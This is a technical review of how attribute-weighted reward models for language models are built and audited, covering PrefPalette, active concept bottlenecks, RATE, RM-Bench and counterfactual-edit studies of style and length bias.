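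Bootstrap intervals measure how much a weight depends on the particular pairs in the dataset. The developer resamples the prompts with replacement and repeats the whole fit many times, including standardization and the choice of penalty. Wedgwood and colleagues used 1,000 repetitions and reported 90% intervals, from the 5th to the 95th percentile. If the interval for a weight includes zero, even its sign is uncertain. A narrow interval can still be far from the true weight. In the earlier example of a noisy attribute score, a large dataset would give a narrow interval around 0.43, although the true weight is 1. A strong penalty can likewise hold the weight of a rare attribute near zero in every sample.

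Refitting the model without one attribute shows which others can take its place. In the same example, removing the attribute score raises the weight on length from 0.29 to 0.50, because length is then the only proxy for quality. Large shifts like this suggest that the remaining weights depend on what else is in the model. If accuracy barely changes after the removal, the data provide little reason to prefer one set of weights over the other. Replacing the language model that supplies the scores is a tougher test, and several weights in the compositional preference model would fail it.

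Developers can add length to the regression directly, as the difference in word count. Topic is the same for both responses, so developers can account for it by letting the weights on length and on the attribute vary by topic, or by fitting a separate regression for each topic. If a weight is positive for coding and zero for medicine, a single weight for all prompts averages the two and may describe neither. Splitting by topic quickly leaves too little data for a rare attribute, since 50 informative pairs spread evenly over ten topics give only five per topic.

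## Training predictors on written contrasts for rare attributes

When too few pairs in a dataset differ in an attribute, no regression method can make up for the shortage. Developers can instead have a language model write text with more or less of the attribute, or choose carefully which real pairs to annotate.

### How PrefPalette writes its training pairs

In *PrefPalette*, Li, Sclar and colleagues (2025) had a language model write the examples. They used comments from Reddit, a discussion site divided into communities whose members vote comments up or down. They wanted to predict which of two comments received more net votes (upvotes minus downvotes) and to show which attributes each community cares about.

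Nine of the 19 attributes describe communication style: formality, verbosity, directness, assertiveness, supportiveness, politeness, sarcasm, humor and empathy. The other ten are the basic human values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism.

For each attribute, the researchers sampled 100 comments from each of 680 communities. Llama 3 405B then wrote five versions of every comment, ranging from very little of the attribute to a great deal. Ideally, the meaning and all other attributes stay the same. Five versions of one comment form ten pairs, so the 340,000 rewritten comments provide 680,000 training pairs per attribute. Humor has as many pairs as formality, regardless of how often each appears on Reddit.

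A small predictor, based on a Llama 3 model with 1 billion parameters, then learns to score the higher-level version above the lower-level one:

$$L_k = -\log \sigma\big(r_k(y_{\text{high}}) - r_k(y_{\text{low}})\big).$$

This is the Bradley-Terry loss with "has more of the attribute" in place of "preferred".

The design addresses several problems with ratings of ordinary text. Both versions come from the same comment, so a humor predictor can't lower its loss just by recognizing the topic. The instruction to the generator supplies the label, which avoids disagreement between raters. And if the rewrites change only one attribute at a time, they break the correlations between attributes that make natural text hard to learn from.

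### How the attributes enter the preference model

The preference model reads a post and a comment and produces a hidden state $h$. Each attribute predictor produces its own hidden state $h_k$ for the comment. An attention layer compares the two and assigns a weight:

$$e_k = \mathbf{w}_3^\top \tanh(W_1 h_k + W_2 h + \mathbf{b}_1) + b_2, \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{e^{e_k}}{\sum_j e^{e_j}}.$$

The matrices and vectors here are all learned parameters. The softmax on the right works as in ArmoRM's gate, so the 19 weights are positive and sum to 1. The model then adds the weighted hidden states to its own and converts the result into a reward:

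$$R(x,y) = \mathbf{w}_p^\top\Big(h + \gamma \sum_k \alpha_k h_k\Big) + b_p.$$

The number $\gamma$ controls how much the attributes count overall. It starts at 0.5 and changes during training. Li and colleagues trained this model with the Bradley-Terry loss on about 6.8 million pairs of real comments, an average of 10,000 per community. They evaluated it on 45 communities.

Running 19 extra models for every comment is expensive, so they also trained the preference model to manage without them. At step $t$ of $T$, the attribute term disappears with probability

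$$p(t) = \min\Big(0.8,\ \frac{t}{0.75\,T}\Big).$$

The probability of dropping the attributes rises from 0 to 0.8 over the first 60% of training and then stays there, so they are absent 56% of the time on average. This attribute dropout pushes the model to store what it learned from the predictors in its own parameters. It also makes the model harder to interpret, because a developer who deploys it without the predictors has no attention weights to inspect, and the full version's weights come from a calculation that the deployed version doesn't perform.

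### Gains in preference accuracy

The paper compares PrefPalette with several simpler models. One of them follows *ValueScope* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2024), an earlier project by some of the same researchers, and adds the time of posting to the model's input.

| Model | Accuracy on 2022 data | Accuracy on January 2023 data |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 57.9 | not reported |
| Bradley-Terry model using post and comment | 80.9 | 56.2 |
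| With time of posting | 83.7 | 68.0 |
| With time and 19 attribute scores, written as text | 84.0 | 68.0 |
| PrefPalette | 84.9 | 69.3 |

Li and colleagues report a 46.6% relative improvement over GPT-4o, a gap of 27 percentage points. However, GPT-4o was not trained on these votes, and the plain Bradley-Terry model closes 23 of those points without any attributes. A better comparison is with the same kind of model without the attributes, which scored 83.7%. Adding the attributes raised that score by 1.2 points. Results varied by only 0.2 to 0.3 points between training runs, so this small gain is probably real.

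Adding the time of posting raised accuracy by 2.8 points, more than twice the gain from adding all 19 attributes. Votes evidently depend on more than a comment's content. *The Language of Approval* (2025), a study of what drives positive feedback on Reddit, is designed to control for the author's reputation and activity as well as timing and community. PrefPalette has no input for reputation. If respected members of a history forum write long comments and get votes partly because people recognize them, the model could attribute some of the effect of reputation to verbosity.

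Results from leaving out groups of attributes give some support to the idea that communities differ in what they reward. In r/humor, accuracy was 87.3% with no attributes, 88.6% with the ten values and 91.8% with the nine style attributes. The larger gain from style makes sense for a community devoted to jokes, and this comparison doesn't require interpreting any weights. Across all 45 communities, the style attributes alone added 0.8 points and the values alone added 0.7. Together they added 1.2, so the two groups seem to contain some of the same information.

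All the trained models did much worse on comments from January 2023, the month after their training data ended. PrefPalette lost 15.6 points, though it still did better than the others. A drop of this size suggests that the models relied heavily on patterns that held only in the 2022 data.

### What the predictors' accuracy covers

On held-out rewrites, the predictors picked the version with more of the attribute between 98.4% and 100% of the time. Li and colleagues conclude that the predictors can reliably extract attributes from text. However, Llama 3 405B wrote both the training and test comments. If the model tends to open very supportive comments with "omg" and an exclamation mark, a predictor that relies on those features will pass the test.

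Tests of similar predictors against human labels suggest how large the gap could be. Park and colleagues trained models to compare real comments on politeness, supportiveness, sarcasm, humor and formality, then had three people annotate each of 450 samples per attribute. The predictors' average F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and have a maximum of 100, ranged from 74.2 to 83.0 depending on the topic. The annotators agreed only moderately, so no predictor could have matched the labels perfectly. These models also learned from GPT-4's judgments instead of rewrites, so the scores don't transfer directly to PrefPalette, though they are far below 98%.

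The one example that Li and colleagues print in full shows how a rewrite can change more than its target. Its five versions of a comment about a medical symptom, ordered from least to most supportive, are 57, 36, 18, 24 and 49 words long. The extremes are also more emotional, with words in capitals, while the middle version is flat. Length alone predicts the order poorly, since the more supportive version is longer in only four of the ten pairs. But length predicts the order perfectly once the predictor has detected the tone. Longer versions are always more supportive among the three from neutral to warm, and shorter ones are among the three from hostile to neutral. A predictor could learn this combination, and a check of its overall correlation with length might not reveal it. One example can't establish how common the pattern is, but anyone with the full set could find out by comparing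 lengths across levels.

Filtering can remove some bad rewrites. Park and colleagues checked theirs for fluency and preserved content, among other things, and kept 67% of the data. PrefPalette's total of 680,000 pairs per attribute is exactly what 100 comments from each of 680 communities would yield if none were removed. *Prompting Large Language Models for Counterfactual Generation* (2023) concludes that the quality of rewrites depends heavily on how well the generator can do the task itself. It reports that model-written rewrites improved smaller models by about 11 percentage points on sentiment classification but made them 4 points worse in another case. Llama 3 405B is much stronger than the models of that time, but stimulation is a subtler property than positive sentiment. Researchers who use rewrites to test finished reward models face the same difficulty and have developed partial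 corrections for it.

All ten pairs from a comment differ in level, so the predictor is never trained on two equally humorous comments and never learns to score them equally. Better rewrites would not solve this problem, which affects rare attributes because most pairs in real data are tied on them.

Suppose a humor predictor outputs the true level plus noise, and the noise in the difference between two comments has a standard deviation of half a level. It would order adjacent levels correctly 97.7% of the time and more distant levels almost always. Its average over the ten pairs would be 99.1%, well within the range that Li and colleagues found. Now apply it to real pairs, 0.5% of which differ in humor by four levels while the rest don't differ at all. The true differences have a variance of $0.005 \times 4^2 = 0.08$, and the noise has a variance of 0.25, so the reliability is

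$$\frac{0.08}{0.08 + 0.25} \approx 0.24.$$

In the earlier example, where the noisy attribute score was about that reliable, length received twice as much weight as the attribute. The assumption about noise is also optimistic, because two versions of one comment share a topic and an author, while two real comments may differ in many ways that affect the predictor. Developers could reduce the problem by adding pairs of different comments with the same level of the attribute and training the predictor to score them equally.

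### What the attention weights show

Li and colleagues present the attention weights as a guide to what communities value, and many of the patterns are plausible. Verbosity matters most in r/AskHistorians, which expects thorough answers, and sarcasm matters most in r/MaliciousCompliance, where people tell stories of following bad orders to the letter. Tradition and humor rank highest in r/2meirl4meirl, which is harder to explain because the community shares gloomy memes.

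To see what a weight means here, we can expand the reward formula. Writing $v_k = \mathbf{w}_p^\top h_k$ gives

$$R(x,y) = \mathbf{w}_p^\top h + \gamma \sum_k \alpha_k v_k + b_p.$$

The weight therefore multiplies $v_k$, not the attribute score. The predictor computes its score by applying its own output layer to $h_k$, but the preference model applies $\mathbf{w}_p$ to the same hidden state, which contains thousands of numbers. Some of those numbers may encode length, topic or general quality. A weight on "humor" is thus a weight on anything useful in the humor predictor's hidden state, which allows far more leakage than a single score would.

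The accuracy results are consistent with this concern. Giving the model the 19 scores as text raised accuracy from 83.7% to 84.0%, and giving it the hidden states through attention raised it to 84.9%, so three quarters of the gain appeared only with the hidden states. Li and colleagues credit the context-sensitive weighting. They may be right, but the two versions differ in both the information they pass on and how they combine it. A useful control would keep the attention layer and replace the predictors with models trained on shuffled attribute labels. If most of the gain remained, that part could not come from the named attributes.

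The weights also have no sign, so they don't show whether an attribute raises or lowers the reward. Suppose a community dislikes sarcasm, and a sarcastic comment gets a sarcasm weight of 0.30 and a $v$ of −2. With $\gamma$ at 0.5, sarcasm lowers the comment's reward by 0.30. A sincere reply gets a weight of 0.10 and a $v$ of 0.5, which raises its reward by 0.025. The average sarcasm weight is 0.20, almost four times the 0.053 that an even split among 19 attributes would give. A list of attributes ranked by average weight would put sarcasm near the top, and readers could easily conclude that the community enjoys it.

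The signed contributions that Wang and colleagues use for mixture-of-experts models would solve this problem, with one adjustment. Their formula is for weights that depend only on the prompt. PrefPalette's weights also depend on the response, so the contribution has to be $\gamma(\alpha_k v_k)$ for one comment minus the same quantity for the other.

Stimulation is a good test of how far the weights can be trusted. It ranks among the top two attributes in r/AskHistorians and r/dataisbeautiful, and first in r/humor, r/confession and r/blackmirror, the three communities from which Li and colleagues show individual predictions. They infer that intellectually engaging content drives preferences in every context. But Borenstein, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Human Values in Online Communities*, give Schwartz's definition of stimulation as "excitement, novelty, and challenge in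 life", which is not the same as being interesting to read. They also found it impractical to test their value classifiers on random Reddit posts because so few express any of the ten values.

A value this rare is unlikely to have decided votes on history answers, confessions and a television series. Perhaps the rewrites with high stimulation are livelier, and voters like lively writing. The hidden state might also carry general information that helps with any prediction. The attention weight would be large in either case.

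Values are also difficult to place on a single scale from low to high. In PrefPalette, a comment at the lowest level of tradition might reject tradition or just not mention it. Under the annotation guidelines from Borenstein and colleagues, "I never went to church" counts as expressing tradition even though it contradicts that value. They therefore trained one model to detect whether a text concerns a value and another to detect whether the text supports or opposes that value. Their detection model's rankings correlated with the annotators' average ranking at 0.51, and the annotators' rankings correlated with one another at 0.63.

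Li and colleagues' discussion of individual predictions shows how easy it is to read too much into attribute weights. They attribute a correct prediction in r/confession to the community's emphasis on empathy and supportiveness, but the top three attributes in their figure are stimulation, directness and hedonism. They also describe a joke about stolen dentures as the comment the model chose, although the figure marks it as the losing comment. The two examples from each community have identical attribute values, so these are probably community averages and can't explain why the model preferred one particular comment.

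### The human check

Li and colleagues compared some of the weights with human judgments. In r/AskHistorians, verbosity and stimulation have high weights, while security and power have low ones. For stimulation, security and power, four trained annotators compared 100 pairs of comments per attribute on a five-point scale, and the researchers correlated the majority rating with the votes. For verbosity, they used the number of characters instead of ratings.

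| Attribute | Community | PrefPalette weight | Correlation with votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | r/AskHistorians | High | 0.12 |
| Stimulation | r/AskHistorians | High | 0.10 |
| Security | r/AskHistorians | Low | −0.04 |
| Power | r/AskHistorians | Low | −0.06 |
| Verbosity | r/HighQualityGifs | Low | −0.06 |

All five correlations fall in the order the weights predict, but 100 pairs are too few to measure effects this small. The 95% confidence interval for stimulation runs from about −0.10 to 0.29, so the data are compatible with no relationship. The gap between stimulation and power could also easily be due to chance. Detecting a true correlation of 0.10 with 80% probability would take about 780 pairs.

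This check compares people's ratings with votes but not with the predictors' scores, so even a larger sample would not show whether the predictors measure the intended attributes. A stimulation predictor that mostly tracked vivid wording could pass. Character counts are a reasonable measure of verbosity, but they can only confirm that longer answers do slightly better in r/AskHistorians, not whether voters there reward length or thoroughness. Treating negative correlations as support for low weights is also odd. If a community strongly disliked displays of power, the model would need a large weight on power to predict its votes.

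Li and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They say that human annotations do not directly validate the learned dimensions, that attention could rely too heavily on spurious correlations, and that practitioners may mistake the attributes for objective truths. Their claim that attributes improve prediction is stronger, and the ablations support it. The weights are best used to generate hypotheses about a community, which can then be tested on real comments.

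### Choosing which labels to buy

Developers can annotate real pairs instead of generating text, and spend their budget on the annotations that teach the model most. *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to a concept-bottleneck model, which first predicts named attributes and then bases its decision only on those predictions. Its reward is a weighted sum of the attribute scores, with weights that depend on the prompt. Unlike PrefPalette, it passes on only scores, not hidden states. Scores can also leak information beyond the attributes they represent, and researchers have begun to measure how much.

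The model predicts a mean score for each attribute and a variance that reflects how uncertain the score is. Both the attribute predictor and the gate are one-layer networks on top of text representations from Llama 2 7B. Laguna and colleagues had GPT-4o judge which of two UltraFeedback responses was better on each of ten attributes: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, safety and readability.

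The model starts with few attribute labels. In each round, an acquisition rule scores every unlabeled combination of a response pair and an attribute, and the researchers obtain labels for the 320 highest-scoring combinations. They add these to a store of up to 32,000 examples, discard the oldest when it is full, and retrain the model. One round might therefore label one pair for correctness and another for safety, without labeling either for all ten attributes.

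Their best rule was expected information gain. Let $p$ be the predicted probability that response A has more of the attribute, and let $H$ be the entropy of the corresponding yes-or-no answer. Averaging over plausible settings of the model's parameters $\theta$, the gain is

$$\text{EIG} = H\big(\mathbb{E}_\theta[p]\big) - \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(p)\big].$$

(The paper prints the two terms in the opposite order, which would make the most informative labels score lowest, so this is presumably a typographical error.)

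Suppose a model predicts which of two answers is funnier, and every plausible setting of the model gives the first answer a 50% chance. Both terms equal 0.69, so the gain is 0. The settings agree that either answer is equally likely to be funnier, perhaps because neither contains a joke. Now suppose half the settings give 90% and the other half give 10%. The average is still 50%, but each setting is fairly confident, with an entropy of 0.33. The gain is 0.37 because a label would show which settings are wrong.

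Laguna and colleagues compared expected information gain with three other rules for choosing labels, over five random seeds. Expected information gain improved attribute accuracy fastest, followed by a rule that combined an attribute's influence on the reward with its variance. Choosing labels by variance alone worked about as well as random selection, possibly because high variance can reflect noise that more labels won't remove. They report these gains as curves, without a table.

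Preference accuracy was about the same under every rule, so developers can get better attribute predictors without giving up accuracy. But they can't tell from preference accuracy which models have the better predictors, so they have to test the attribute scores directly.

The experiment is easier than a real application because Laguna and colleagues constructed the preference labels as a linear combination of GPT-4o's ten attribute ratings, so no attribute was missing and a weighted sum was the right form for the reward. Comparing the learned weights with the ones they used to create the labels would have been a strong test of interpretability, but they evaluated attribute accuracy and preference accuracy instead.

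The benefit also disappeared when they switched to representations from Llama 3 8B, which already correlated strongly with the attributes. They suspect that this newer model had seen UltraFeedback during its original training. It may also represent the attributes better. In either case, careful selection helps less when the underlying model already makes an attribute easy to predict.

### Needs and risks of the two approaches

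None of the ten attributes in that experiment is as rare as humor on a tax forum, so it is still uncertain how well selection works for rare attributes. It could greatly reduce the number of labels needed. If 50 pairs out of 10,000 differ in humor, perfect selection would find them all with 50 labels, while random annotation finds about one for every 200 humor labels. With 320 labels per round spread evenly over ten attributes, random annotation would find one such pair about every six rounds.

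Selection can approach this only if the model is uncertain about the right pairs. A model that has seen hardly any jokes may be confident that a dry one isn't funny, so that joke is never selected for labeling. Choosing some examples at random offers some protection. *Concepts Worth Having* (2026), which applies a similar method to images, draws a random pool of 95 photographs with 39 possible labels each, then collects the 2,340 most uncertain of the 3,705 labels. The same number of labels would fully cover 60 photographs. A larger pool allows more selective choices but increases the risk of choosing uninformative examples.

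With written contrasts, the developer doesn't have to find jokes, because the generator can write as many as needed. But the generator must be able to vary humor without also changing length or tone, and PrefPalette required 340,000 rewrites per attribute, or about 6.5 million in total. Annotation uses real text and needs far fewer examples, but the judge must be able to tell the attributes apart. If the judge is a language model, its labels can reintroduce the halo effect.

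A developer could usefully combine the two methods by training a first predictor on written contrasts, using it to search real data for pairs that probably differ in humor, and having people annotate those pairs along with a random sample. The annotations would show whether the predictor works on text that the generator of the contrasts didn't write.

Neither method measures how much people care about humor, because that information comes from preference labels and rewriting comments adds no new ones. If only 50 pairs of real comments in a community differ in humor, the model can learn humor's effect on votes only from those 50, even if the humor predictor was trained on 680,000 written pairs. Li and colleagues leave open how their findings extend to attributes with such sparse preference signals. To estimate a rare attribute's weight well, developers would have to collect new preferences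 on pairs that differ in that attribute.

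## Rewriting experiments that change one attribute

Researchers can use written contrasts to test a finished reward model as well as to train an attribute predictor. They change one attribute of a response, try to keep everything else the same, and score both the original and the edited version, called a counterfactual rewrite. If the score changes, the edit caused the change, which a correlation or regression on existing text can't establish. But the edit may have changed more than the intended attribute.

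### A grid of edits and scores

With an attribute-weighted model, researchers can record every attribute score after each edit, not just the total reward. Suppose a model gives correctness a weight of 2.0 and verbosity a weight of 0.5, as in the boiled egg example. A researcher edits the short, correct answer about eggs to make three versions. One is padded with words that add no information, one has a wrong boiling time, and one has both changes. The table gives invented changes in each score for two models. The models share a verbosity head, but one has a sound correctness head and the other has a contaminated one.

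| Edit | Verbosity | Correctness, sound head | Correctness, contaminated head | Reward, sound model | Reward, contaminated model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add padding | +0.40 | 0 | +0.15 | +0.20 | +0.50 |
| Add an error | 0 | −0.30 | −0.30 | −0.60 | −0.60 |
| Add both | +0.40 | −0.30 | −0.15 | −0.40 | −0.10 |

The verbosity head responds to padding but not to the error, as it should. The contaminated correctness head responds to the error, so it would pass a test that only added mistakes. But padding also raises its score, which reveals the fault.

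The total reward isn't enough to locate the fault. Padding adds 0.50 to the contaminated model's reward, but it would add the same amount in a model with a sound correctness head and a verbosity weight of 1.25. Setting the contaminated model's verbosity weight to zero would remove only 0.20 of the 0.50.

When a response is edited, the change in ArmoRM's reward is exactly the weighted sum of the changes in its attribute scores, because the gate that sets the weights takes only the prompt as input. In PrefPalette, an edit can also change the weights.

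Some off-target changes are legitimate. For instance, cutting a necessary fact from a response should lower both its verbosity and correctness scores. Researchers therefore need to decide what each cell should contain before they run the test. The grid can expose a predictor shortcut, but not a weight shortcut, such as a verbosity weight that stands in for citations.

### Why RATE rewrites twice

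Language models make rewriting easy, but they also make changes that nobody requested. GPT-4o, for example, nearly always corrects typos, whatever else it was told to do. *RATE* (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators; Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) corrects for such changes when estimating the average effect of an attribute on the reward.

They demonstrated the problem by testing whether a film review's reward depends on starting with a vowel, which it presumably shouldn't. They added typos only to the reviews that started with a vowel, then scored the reviews with FsfairX. One misspelled review had a reward of −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant but also fixed the typos, and the reward rose to −5.6. Comparing the original with this rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the reward by 2 points. When GPT-4o rewrote the new version to start with a vowel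 again, the reward stayed at −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites gives the correct answer of zero, because neither contains typos.

RATE applies this comparison to every response. Let $\text{Re}(y,w)$ be a rewrite of response $y$ that has the attribute if $w = 1$ and lacks it if $w = 0$. The estimated effect for one response is

$$\delta = \begin{cases} R(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,0),1)) - R(\text{Re}(y,0)) & \text{if } y \text{ has the attribute,} \\ R(\text{Re}(y,1)) - R(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,1),0)) & \text{if it does not.} \end{cases}$$

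To see when this works, suppose the reward is $f(w,z) + g(\xi)$. Here $w$ is the attribute, $z$ covers features that rewriting never changes, such as the topic, and $\xi$ covers features that it might change, such as spelling. Take a response that has the attribute, and let $\xi_0$ be its original spelling and other changeable features. On average, the two methods give

$$\text{one rewrite:}\quad f(1,z) - f(0,z) + g(\xi_0) - \mathbb{E}\,g(\tilde\xi),$$

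$$\text{two rewrites:}\quad f(1,z) - f(0,z) + \mathbb{E}\,g(\tilde\xi) - \mathbb{E}\,g(\tilde\xi),$$

where $\tilde\xi$ stands for those features after a rewrite. The last two terms cancel only in the second line.

The proof assumes that the unwanted changes follow the same distribution whether GPT-4o adds or removes the attribute, so it can't fix more typos when adding the attribute than when removing it. The proof also assumes that the effect of these changes on the reward simply adds to the effect of everything else. Reber and colleagues present these as sufficient conditions, to show that imperfect rewrites can sometimes give a valid estimate.

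A single rewrite can also give the right average by chance. Its errors have opposite signs for responses that start with the attribute and responses that start without it, so they cancel if the two groups are equally large and equally untidy. They don't cancel when one group has more typos, as in the vowel test.

### How well RATE works

Reber and colleagues varied the share of misspelled words in the vowel test. RATE's estimate stayed near zero throughout, while the single-rewrite and naive estimates became more negative as that share increased. The naive estimate is the average reward of responses with the attribute minus the average reward of those without it.

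In a second test, they replaced the reward model with a sentiment classifier, whose output should not depend on length. They resampled about 9,000 film reviews so that the share of positive reviews that were long rose from 50% to 100%. As it rose, the naive estimate of length's effect changed greatly, the single-rewrite estimate was close to zero but drifted downward, and RATE's estimate did not drift. They also estimated the effect of helpfulness on ArmoRM's reward while strengthening the correlation between helpfulness and complexity in HelpSteer data. RATE's estimate again stayed nearly constant. The true effect is unknown here, so the result shows that the estimate is stable, but not that it is accurate.

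On several leading reward models, the naive method gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. Reber and colleagues suggest that reported length bias may be mainly an artifact of naive evaluation. They also examined OffsetBias, a reward model designed to correct several biases in FsfairX, including length bias. By RATE's estimate, OffsetBias reduced length bias less than the naive comparison implies, and it may have started penalizing complexity.

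The paper prints ArmoRM's rewards for eight randomly chosen answers from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. For these answers, the average effect of being longer is 0.019 using single-rewrite differences and 0.002 using RATE's differences. If ArmoRM's rewards are multiplied by 100, as in the initial setting for its gate training, an effect of 0.019 means that the longer answer is preferred 87% of the time, and an effect of 0.002 means 55%. The four answers that started short gained 0.029 on average when GPT-4o lengthened them but lost only 0.004 when it shortened them again, so most of the gain came from something that remained after the shortening, perhaps tidier writing.

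Eight answers are too few to determine how much ArmoRM rewards length. Another possible explanation for the small second change is that the second rewrite changed the length less. RATE treats length as either present or absent, but one rewrite can add 100 words and the next can remove only 30. Dividing each reward difference by the difference in word count would help to separate the two explanations.

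### Varying correctness and style in RM-Bench

RATE changes one attribute at a time. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) varies correctness and style separately, so that researchers can see which one a reward model follows when they conflict. The benchmark has about 1,300 prompts across chat, safety, math and code, each with a correct (or appropriate) response and a wrong one. In chat, GPT-4o inserted factual errors into good responses, and human annotators checked the results. In math and code, the researchers sampled many GPT-4o responses and used known answers or unit tests to pick one right and one wrong.

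GPT-4o then rewrote each response in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting. Pairing every style of the correct response with every style of the wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt. Liu and colleagues call a comparison "easy" if the correct response has the more elaborate style, "normal" if the styles match, and "hard" if the wrong response does.

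| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 |
| FsfairX | 86.5 | 71.3 | 43.3 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 |

A model that ignored style would have about the same accuracy in all three columns. Skywork's model had the highest average accuracy of the nearly 40 that Liu and colleagues tested, yet it did worse than chance on hard pairs, with only 28.4% accuracy in math and 30.7% in code. SOLAR has the opposite pattern and seems to favor plain, short responses, so a high hard score alone doesn't show that a model ignores style.

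The benchmark also includes a partial version of the grid. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, which Nvidia released in 2024, gives each response a correctness score and a verbosity score. Liu and colleagues plotted these scores for the concise and the detailed plain-text responses. If both scores were perfectly accurate, correct responses would score higher on correctness than wrong ones whatever their length, and detailed responses would score higher on verbosity than concise ones whether or not they were correct. The correctness score separated correct responses from wrong ones only in the safety domain. In math and code, the two groups overlapped heavily.

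The overlap is good evidence that the correctness score misses many errors, but it is not good evidence that the score tracks length instead. A mostly random score would also produce overlap. The plot also combines responses to different prompts, so a small but consistent gap within each pair could be hard to see. Any such gap must be modest, since the model's overall accuracy was only about 60% in both domains. The success in safety is less impressive because a refusal and harmful instructions differ in much more than correctness.

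Later studies have found related problems in other models. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues examined attribute scores on RM-Bench, using pairs of responses that should have similar complexity and verbosity. The multi-attribute models they studied still had considerable bias on both scores in individual comparisons. In *When Residualization Helps an Audit* (2026), a public reward model chose between a correct and a buggy solution to a Python problem. It picked the correct solution 50.7% of the time when that solution was terse and the buggy one had comments, and 61.5% when the correct solution had the comments.

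Longer text doesn't always score higher, however. *One Bias After Another* tested five reward models on grade-school math, using a language model to expand solutions to at least two or three times their length without changing the answer. An older DeBERTa model was right 49.5% of the time when the correct solution was concise and 83.7% when it was verbose. The other four were more accurate when the correct solution was concise (75% to 85%) than when it was verbose (56% to 71%). These four models may penalize padding in math, or spelling out every step of a wrong solution may make the mistake easier to detect. Either way, a length effect measured on one model with one kind of edit may not apply to other models or edits.

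### Comparing models with people

A reward model that prefers lists to paragraphs isn't necessarily using a shortcut, because people may prefer lists too. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) therefore showed the same edited pairs to models and people. They studied length, structure (such as list formatting), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, with 100 queries for each. GPT-4o rewrote both responses in every pair, following RATE's double rewriting. Three people judged each pair, and the majority choice counted as the human preference.

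All four reward models in the study were trained on the same Skywork preference data. They preferred the structured version 89.5% of the time and the longer version 60.1% of the time. Across the five features, the models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. For vagueness and jargon, the rate was above 50%, which is worse than chance. Three language models acting as judges had a different weakness: they chose the sycophantic response roughly 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

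Disagreement was lowest for structure, at about 15%, but this may not mean that the models distinguish appropriate lists from inappropriate ones. People and models preferred the structured version about equally often. If both preferred it 89.5% of the time, independently of each other, they would disagree on $2 \times 0.895 \times 0.105 \approx 19\%$ of pairs, which is only slightly more than the observed rate.

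Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of these preferences in 2,500 of the Skywork training pairs. Annotators had chosen the structured response in 65.5% of the pairs where only one was structured, and the response with jargon in 54.4% of the pairs where only one contained it. A reward model could learn either pattern, but the size of the imbalance can't be the whole explanation. The imbalance is larger for structure, yet the models' preference for structure roughly matches people's, while their preference for jargon is far too strong. The annotators' percentages also come from natural pairs, in which a response with jargon may be better for other reasons.

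On the edited pairs, where little else differed, the five features had an average correlation of +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's. People slightly disliked the features, while the model tended to favor them. We would expect this if the features had accompanied quality in the training data and the model had learned to reward the features themselves.

To correct the models, Bharadwaj and colleagues found training pairs in which neither response had a given feature. They used GPT-4o to add the feature to the rejected response, then trained the models to keep preferring the chosen one. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and performance on RewardBench hardly changed. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy.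 DynaCF also uses perturbed responses in training.

The increases are a predictable side effect of the method. Every new pair teaches the model that the feature makes a response worse, even when people like it. The base models already preferred structure about as often as people did and sycophancy less often, so reducing both preferences moved the models further from human preferences. Measuring human preferences on edited pairs first would show which features need correcting.

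### Explaining a single decision

The experiments so far measure average effects, but a developer may want to know why a model preferred one particular response. *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) edits both responses in a pair and checks which edits reverse the model's preference. The edits cover 15 attributes, including correctness, harmlessness, assertiveness and verbosity. For each attribute, GPT-4o identifies the relevant words. It then rewrites the preferred response to be worse on that attribute, or the rejected response to be better, concentrating on those words.

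If an edit reverses the preference, the edited response is called a counterfactual, and the attribute counts as strongly relevant to the decision. Otherwise, the response is called a semifactual, and the attribute counts as weakly relevant. With small open reward models, the method found counterfactuals for both responses in 80% of pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data, 69% from its harmlessness data and 33% from HelpSteer2. Edits that didn't target an attribute produced counterfactuals for both responses in at most 26% of pairs.

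One example concerns betting on dog fights. The reward model correctly preferred a response that avoided the question. Adding discussion of dog fights to that response lowered its reward, as it should, but making it disrespectful to the user or adding false information raised its reward. Adding advice on how to spot a winning dog also raised the rejected response's reward. The model's original choice did not reveal any of these faults because it was correct.

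In another example, two models both correctly preferred a response that protected the owner of a phone number. Making this response less appropriate or less assertive reversed the first model's preference, while only the edits for sensitivity and informativeness reversed the second's. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the second model had a more trustworthy basis for its choice. It had been trained on harmlessness data and the first had not, which supports their conclusion.

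Whether an edit reverses a preference also depends on how close the original decision was. An edit that lowers a response's reward by 0.5 points reverses a lead of 0.4 but not a lead of 0.6, although the attribute matters equally in both cases. A model whose leads are typically small will therefore appear more sensitive to every edit. The change in reward is a better measure of an attribute's effect, provided the rewards are on the same scale. In an attribute-weighted model, developers could also check which head's score changed. If disrespect raised the reward through the honesty head, for instance, they would know to examine that head.

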